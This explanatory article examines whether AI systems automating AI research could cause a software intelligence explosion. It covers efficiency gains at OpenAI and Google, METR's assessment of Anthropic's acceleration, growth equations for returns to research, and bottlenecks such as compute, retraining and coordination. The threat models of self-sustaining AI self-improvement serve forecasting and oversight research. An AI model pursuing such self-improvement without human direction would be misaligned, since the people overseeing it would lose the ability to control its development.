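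| Gain | Work from the same compute or budget | Share of a doubling | Equal gains needed for tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, data-centre scheduling | 1.007× | 0.01 | about 330 |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini training time | 1.01× | 0.01 | about 230 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, draft model | 1.15× | 0.20 | 16 to 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, kernels | 1.25× | 0.32 | 10 to 11 |
| Both GPT-5.6 Sol gains together | 1.44× | 0.52 | 6 to 7 |

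The last row is a high estimate because it assumes that the two gains are independent and that a better draft model speeds up all serving work. Drafting helps only with writing answers, not with reading questions.

Half a doubling is also small compared with the normal rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability has been falling about 3.2-fold a year, which is 1.7 doublings of efficiency. At that rate, GPT-5.6 Sol's two measured gains together equal less than four months of progress. They may well be part of the usual trend, with a model now doing work that engineers would otherwise have done.

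Gains like these would become dramatic only if they kept coming at the same size, and they can't all come from the same source. A kernel that already reaches half of a chip's peak speed has room for only three more speedups of 1.25 times. A tenfold improvement would require AI systems to find better training methods, better data or smaller models that do the same job. The approach that OpenAI and Google have used is harder to apply to those improvements. A computer can time a kernel in seconds, so a model can try thousands of versions. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

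The saved computing would also have to go into research. OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, and that it wants to pass the savings on to customers by making AI cheaper and more widely available.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic has published the most about how much AI contributes to AI research as a whole. In a September 2026 proposal for measuring the pace of development, it estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate would be skewed if those models tend to overrate or underrate Claude's part. The 26 percent is a share of the work, so it isn't comparable with the estimate that AI-driven research took 12 percent of research compute in one week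 of July.

By June 2026 Claude was writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also pointed to outside tests, including CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce a paper, but that is very different from coming up with the idea for one.

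Progress doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion to the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before, but that Anthropic thought this overstated the gain in their productivity. The median employee guessed that AI made them about four times as productive. Even a fourfold rise in productivity wouldn't make progress four times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

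Estimates differ on how much overall progress speeds up when AI makes a developer's staff faster. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to speed up its staff roughly ten times more than it already was for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is far too high. Its guess is that progress would double if the staff did everything about five times as fast, and it puts the figure implied by another group's forecasting model at around eight. By Redwood's estimate, a true fourfold speed-up would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, so either the employees were overestimating their own productivity or the company was underestimating its effect on progress.

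Employees' guesses are a poor way to settle this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Controlled trials have also become difficult. In an earlier trial, METR gave experienced programmers tasks with and without AI and found that the models of early 2025 slowed them down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models do speed programmers up, but that the method can no longer measure by how much. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to work without it. Others now run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is a poor measure of how fast they work.

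### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure directly whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

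METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

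That interval understates the uncertainty because the estimate also depends on how one analyses the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's analyses. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this difference could arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too fast, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

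METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which leaves better methods and data, whether people or AI produced them. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would be adding about 0.7, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, AI would be adding about 0.3.

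The 80 percent figure is the weakest of METR's numbers, since progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI assistance was still slight then. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so that earlier acceleration can't explain the new one, but another human discovery of the same kind could. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. When its Mythos Preview model scored well above the previous trend, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and similarly attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

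Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. In a commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

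METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He also points out how much outsiders miss when they see only released models. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed, though one could argue this from the released models alone.

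Whether the true figure is slightly above or below 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2 and a statement that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

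METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's stock-market filing in November said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The uncertainty range, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to settle a question that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

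### What people still do

All of these measurements favour work with a clear test of success. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and models do less well on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work in November. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of the six have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

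People also still supply the tests for these systems' work. OpenAI's staff decided that GPT-5.6 Sol should work on serving costs, and they built tools to check its kernels. Google's programmers write the evaluator before AlphaEvolve can begin. So the second claim in the chain is only partly true today. AI systems produce efficiency gains, including some that engineers had missed or had no time to look for, but no company has shown a system that chooses what to improve, judges the result and trains its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

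The human share of the work may be shrinking quickly. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year. The extrapolation is based on a short series of ratings by Anthropic's own models. Companies also tend to start by automating the work that is easiest to specify and check, so the remaining work may take longer to automate than the first 26 percent did.

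## When each gain speeds up the next

If AI systems took over all the research work that people at AI companies still do, progress would jump, because a company can run far more copies of a model than it can hire researchers. After that, each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but it would also use up one of the easier ideas, so the next gain would take more work. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends largely on one number, the returns to research.

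### The growth equation

Economists describe both effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of AI technology and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant that converts effort into progress. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *λ* is 0.5. The exponent *β*, which is above zero, describes how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δR*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>−*β*</sup>, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth as technology advances.

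Under full automation, *R* no longer stays fixed. AI copies do all the research, so *R* equals the stock of chips multiplied by their efficiency *ν* (the Greek letter nu), which is the amount of research each chip supports. Efficiency rises with technology as *ν* = *A*<sup>*η*</sup>, where *η* describes how strongly better technology reduces the cost of running AI. If the stock of chips is constant, putting these into the equation gives

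growth rate of *ν* ∝ *ν*<sup>*λ*(1−1/*r*)</sup>, where *r* = *λη*/*β*.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises, and when *r* is below 1, growth slows. When *r* is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals.

The returns to research, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An example with *λ* = 1 shows why the threshold for *r* is 1. Suppose AI researchers have done 100 units of work and *r* is 2. Efficiency doubles when the total reaches 141 units and again at 200, so the first doubling takes 41 units of work and the second takes 59. The second doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, but the workforce has doubled by then, so it takes only 71 percent as long. If *r* is 0.8, efficiency doubles at 238 units and again at 566. The second doubling then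 takes 2.4 times as much work as the first, and even a doubled workforce needs 19 percent longer.

If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this many months:

| Doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 6.0 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 12 | 24.0 |
| **First ten together** | **3.3 years** | **10 years** | **24.6 years** |

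Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 2, all later doublings would fit into the next few weeks, because all the doubling periods together, including the first ten, add up to only about 3.4 times the first one. Something would stop this before efficiency became infinite, such as a limit on how efficient software can be. At *r* = 0.8, progress slows but doesn't stop, and efficiency still rises a thousandfold within 25 years.

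A smaller *λ* leaves the threshold at 1 but makes both the acceleration and the fading more gradual. With *r* = 2 and *λ* = 0.5, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the one before.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate *r* from past human research. They divide the growth rate of efficiency in a field by the growth rate of research effort in that field. If efficiency doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, *r* would be 2.

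Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, used such evidence to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then made their own estimate for a simulation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, among other fields, in research that the institute summarises in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at several branches of AI. Tadepalli lists these results beside his own:

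| Estimate | Field measured | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
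| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The inputs are also hard to measure. Counts of researchers or published papers in one field miss ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision methods that contributed a good deal to language models.

These estimates depend heavily on judgement, as Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 shows. They started from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because efficient training also makes models more capable, and to 4 because models also improve after pretraining. They then lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because much past progress came from ideas that each new scale of hardware opened up. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because returns would probably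 worsen before full automation arrived. Without the first adjustment, the final estimate would be below 1. A separate estimate of theirs, which leaves out capability gains, falls between 1 and 2, but it doesn't include the later downward adjustments.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, to estimate the possible effect of full automation. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared.

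That result also depends on how fast progress is at the start. In the growth equation with *λ* = 1, if efficiency is initially tripling every year, progress takes about 1.7 years to become ten times as fast at *r* = 1.9, but nearly five years at *r* = 1.2. At the lower value, progress could speed up tenfold within a year and a half only if it began much faster, for instance because automation gave it an immediate boost.

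### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

The growth equation treats all research effort as interchangeable, which Tadepalli thinks is implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

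Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share *α* of them, called *capability*, and only people can do the rest. Extra work on one task can't fully make up for neglecting another. *Efficiency* means how much work a chip supports on the tasks AI can do. Doing the same task better with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole project. However much AI labour is available, research output can't exceed

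*L*(1 − *α*)<sup>−1/(1−*σ*)</sup>,

where *L* is what the human researchers could produce alone and *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another. Tadepalli sets *σ* at 0.61. With that value, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI can do nine-tenths of them, the limit is about 370-fold. These limits are very sensitive to *σ*. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, they drop to twofold and tenfold.

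If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. A model that could do nearly every research task but never became cheaper to run would be like a large staff that never grew. Research progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

A software intelligence explosion in this model therefore requires both of these conditions:

*r*<sub>E</sub> = *λη*/*β* > 1 and *r*<sub>C</sub> = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1

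The efficiency returns, *r*<sub>E</sub>, are the same *r* as before, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns, *r*<sub>C</sub>, are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The symbol *μ* describes how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as technology improves. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

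Tadepalli estimates *r*<sub>E</sub> by dividing the logarithm of his figure for the yearly gain in efficiency (2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff at the leading companies (about 2.4-fold). This gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. A doubling of research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

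He measures capability by METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In the trend he used, this horizon doubled every 131 days. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, and counts only the software part. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

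That figure relies on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks in his sample took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, whereas research projects can last for months. If he had fitted the curve to every task longer than one hour, his estimate of the capability returns would have been about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. The efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56 percent of them, the capability returns in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose, which are based on noisy data from past AI development, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion.

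He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

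The four estimates behind his efficiency figure disagree widely. One, from Gundlach and colleagues' study of training methods, counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, which amounted to 2.6-fold in eleven years. If that were the right measure, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and an explosion would be impossible. The estimate from the cost of running models implies returns of about 1.4. An explosion with a fixed stock of chips could not rely on ever-larger training runs, so the average of these figures is weak evidence about whether one could happen. Epoch AI argues in its review of software progress that some earlier analyses of an explosion used estimates that were too conservative.

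METR has since found that time horizons are growing faster, doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). With the other inputs unchanged, this raises the capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1. The efficiency returns stay at 1.07, because a longer time horizon doesn't show that a model has become cheaper to run on a given task. Since efficiency was already the weaker condition, the new trend hardly changes how often the simulations would end in an explosion, but it suggests that AI will be able to do most research tasks sooner.

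Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace that compute, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

### How strong the feedback is now

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would head in the long run. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

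(returns to research) × (rise in research productivity per capability point) × (capability points gained from better algorithms)

Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying a model's effective compute by 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms) adds 6.5 points, so the third number is 6.5. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each point made research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a company would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7 raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

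The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI gave engineers no speed-up then, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees have since reported is real, productivity rose about 9 percent per point. Even that estimate is probably too high, because employees' guesses about such gains are unreliable. An average of 15 percent per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

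But the average could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added about 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

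The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency were rising tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort were still only tripling, the returns to research would be about 2.1. Each capability point would then need to add only about 7 percent for the feedback to be strong enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster as companies have put AI agents to work, which would push the threshold back up.

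METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is consistent with AI research tools still being below the threshold. AI assistance can speed up a company's progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining, because the company is also adding staff and chips. Chan and colleagues, who cite this work, agree that the tools haven't reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

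### How fast and how far an explosion might go

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after full automation. They imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so that its research labour grows 900-fold. Its stock of chips stays the same. After that, each doubling of software quality changes the time needed for the next doubling by a factor of

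2<sup>*p*(1/*r*−1)</sup>.

The exponent *p* describes how much extra research labour speeds up progress when experimental compute is fixed. Their middle value is 0.3, which means that doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. They drew this and three other inputs at random from wide ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
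| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the immediate speed-up is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. If half of AI progress comes from software, their average guess implies that software progress would become about 10 times as fast. A simple economic calculation gave 15 times. The middle estimate is lower because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

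To estimate the distance to the limits, they assumed that people learn 100 to a million times as efficiently as the first fully automated researchers would. They then multiplied this by 10,000 to 10 billion to account for possible improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and longer study than a human lifetime allows. They call this input a massive uncertainty. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so every explosion eventually ends.

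In 57 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year. At least ten years of progress took place within one year in 18 percent of them, and within four months in 12 percent. Davidson and Houlden define "AI progress" as the combined effect of better software and more compute at recent rates. They attribute half of it to each, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

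Most of the speed in a typical simulation comes from the immediate boost. If software progress becomes eight times as fast, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress, even without further acceleration. Compounding adds little, because with *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. *r* also falls as software improves. It drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then starts to slow. Dramatic acceleration requires *r* to start much higher or the limits to be very far away.

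Even the moderate cases would have large effects. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of what a company might gain from a millionfold rise in effective compute, equal to about six years of progress at recent rates. The company might be able to run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. On that estimate, a company that began with 30,000 systems at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million systems well above that level.

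The results change little when Davidson and Houlden allow for the time needed to train new models. When they model AI taking over research gradually, more of the simulations, 32 percent, produce ten years of progress in one year. They have little confidence in the exact numbers, and their model leaves out what the AI systems would do to improve software.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

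In the growth equation, efficiency becomes infinite by a definite date if *r* stays above 1. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this outcome is harder to reach than the equation implies, because the equation treats feedback as continuous. In practice, AI improves in steps, since developers have to finish a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord borrows the term *generation time* for the length of one cycle of this feedback loop.

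If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each can bring a larger gain than the last, so growth can be faster than exponential, but four finite gains can't add up to an infinite one. Growth can become infinite by a definite date only if the generations keep getting shorter quickly enough. If they take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. Shortening them from a year to half a year, a third, a quarter and so on is too slow, because their total length grows without limit.

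Ord proves that efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains don't have to grow from one generation to the next. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, and their first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years.

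Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the earlier table for *r* = 2, the fifth doubling of efficiency takes three months. To keep up with the table after that, a developer with three-month generations would have to get more than one doubling from each generation or shorten the generations. Some improvement loops are much faster. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

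Ord therefore thinks an explosion could go through several phases. Progress would begin at the steady exponential rate that human research produces. As AI took over more of the work, generations would become shorter and growth would speed up. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would settle into a new, much faster exponential. Finally, it would level off as AI approached some ceiling. The growth equation might describe the second phase well but be wrong about the later ones.

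Present measurements are therefore a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on how returns and generation times behave later. A value of *r* above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and a value below 1 can't rule one out. Ord describes a capability measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Growth that kept accelerating like this would be faster than any exponential, yet it would never become infinite. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

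He also warns against reading too much into METR's time horizons. An infinite horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The model could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. This is a problem for Tadepalli's capability estimate, which assumes that as horizons lengthen, models will be able to do more of the remaining research tasks.

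Most of the models, including the growth equation as used here, describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. They may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent, which might speed up research more than adding copies would.

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously. He doesn't think a milder speed-up would be safe either. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

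## What could slow or stop the loop

The growth equation assumes AI workers could do research by themselves, but they would also need chips for experiments, time for training runs, data to learn from and a way to divide up the work. If any of these didn't keep up with the growing workforce, it could hold back everything else.

### Chips for experiments

Suppose automation gives a company a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips. AI researchers could use the extra labour to choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. But they might eventually run out of questions they can answer by thinking, and the supply of chips would then limit how fast research could proceed.

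The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research labour and experimental compute, not the separate research tasks in Tadepalli's model. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits research output however much labour is added. The table shows what would happen to a company that had been spending two-thirds of its research budget on compute, roughly the share that Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate for a leading developer in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

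| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 0.8 | 3.6× | 5.1× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 170× | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next one easier. Human researchers would then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the returns to research are multiplied by labour's share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide *r* by three, which lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts their other central estimates below 1 as well.

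Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. The more easily a company can replace staff with compute, the more it should have shifted towards compute, so Whitfill and Wu compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices.

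In one version of the model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58. This means that when staff became twice as expensive relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If labour and compute replace each other that easily, a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The other version counts experiments close in size to the latest models, instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that staff can't replace these experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour would achieve nothing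 without more experiments.

The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, efficiency gains don't let a company run more of them. Suppose a company has enough research compute for nine experiments the size of its latest training run. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, each experiment accomplishes ten times as much, but so does the next full training run, which the experiments have to match. The company can therefore still run only nine. But if runs a thousandth of that size are just as informative, it can run 9,000. And if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the number of useful experiments would keep rising on the same chips.

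The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, which implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research as for final training runs that year. An error of the same size every year wouldn't distort the results, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both. The first estimate is also sensitive to method. It stayed well above 1 when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or used only DeepMind, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute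 differently.

An AI company could test directly whether a shortage of chips would hold back research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. If doubling labour alone produced nearly as much progress as doubling both, chips would not be much of a bottleneck. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Very few organisations could check this at the frontier, because it requires a frontier-sized run.

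Researchers may also depend on large experiments partly because they have had more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI system with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories do now. But the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Even if labour couldn't replace chips at all, research would speed up as companies bought more of them.

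### Training runs that take months

The generation time Ord describes depends largely on how long training runs take, because a better training method can't produce a better AI researcher until someone has trained a new model with it.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an explosion somewhat but not stop progress from accelerating. A developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs, so each new model improves by less but new models arrive more often. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a developer whose runs last 90 days can train a model with ten times the effective compute in the same time. Or it can match the old model in nine days, or train one with 3.3 times the effective compute in 30 days.

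The length of the delay depends on how long training runs are when the explosion starts. The research note's theoretical analysis assumes companies have already been shortening their runs for some time, while its spreadsheet simulation starts with longer runs and finds a longer delay.

Developers can also avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again. Some improvements need no retraining, such as the kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote, which made the model cheaper to run. But developers can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because each update to the weights starts from the result of the previous one.

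### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research in general has steps that must wait for earlier ones. However many engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. The usual growth equation accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work but not for this limit, so with enough researchers it permits any speed of progress.

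Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, uses the term *parallelization technology* for whatever lets people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is the software Anthropic built to run teams of agents. In his model, the amount of useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers and can barely keep them all usefully busy. If an efficiency gain gives it ten million, the extra nine million add nothing until the company gets better at coordinating them.

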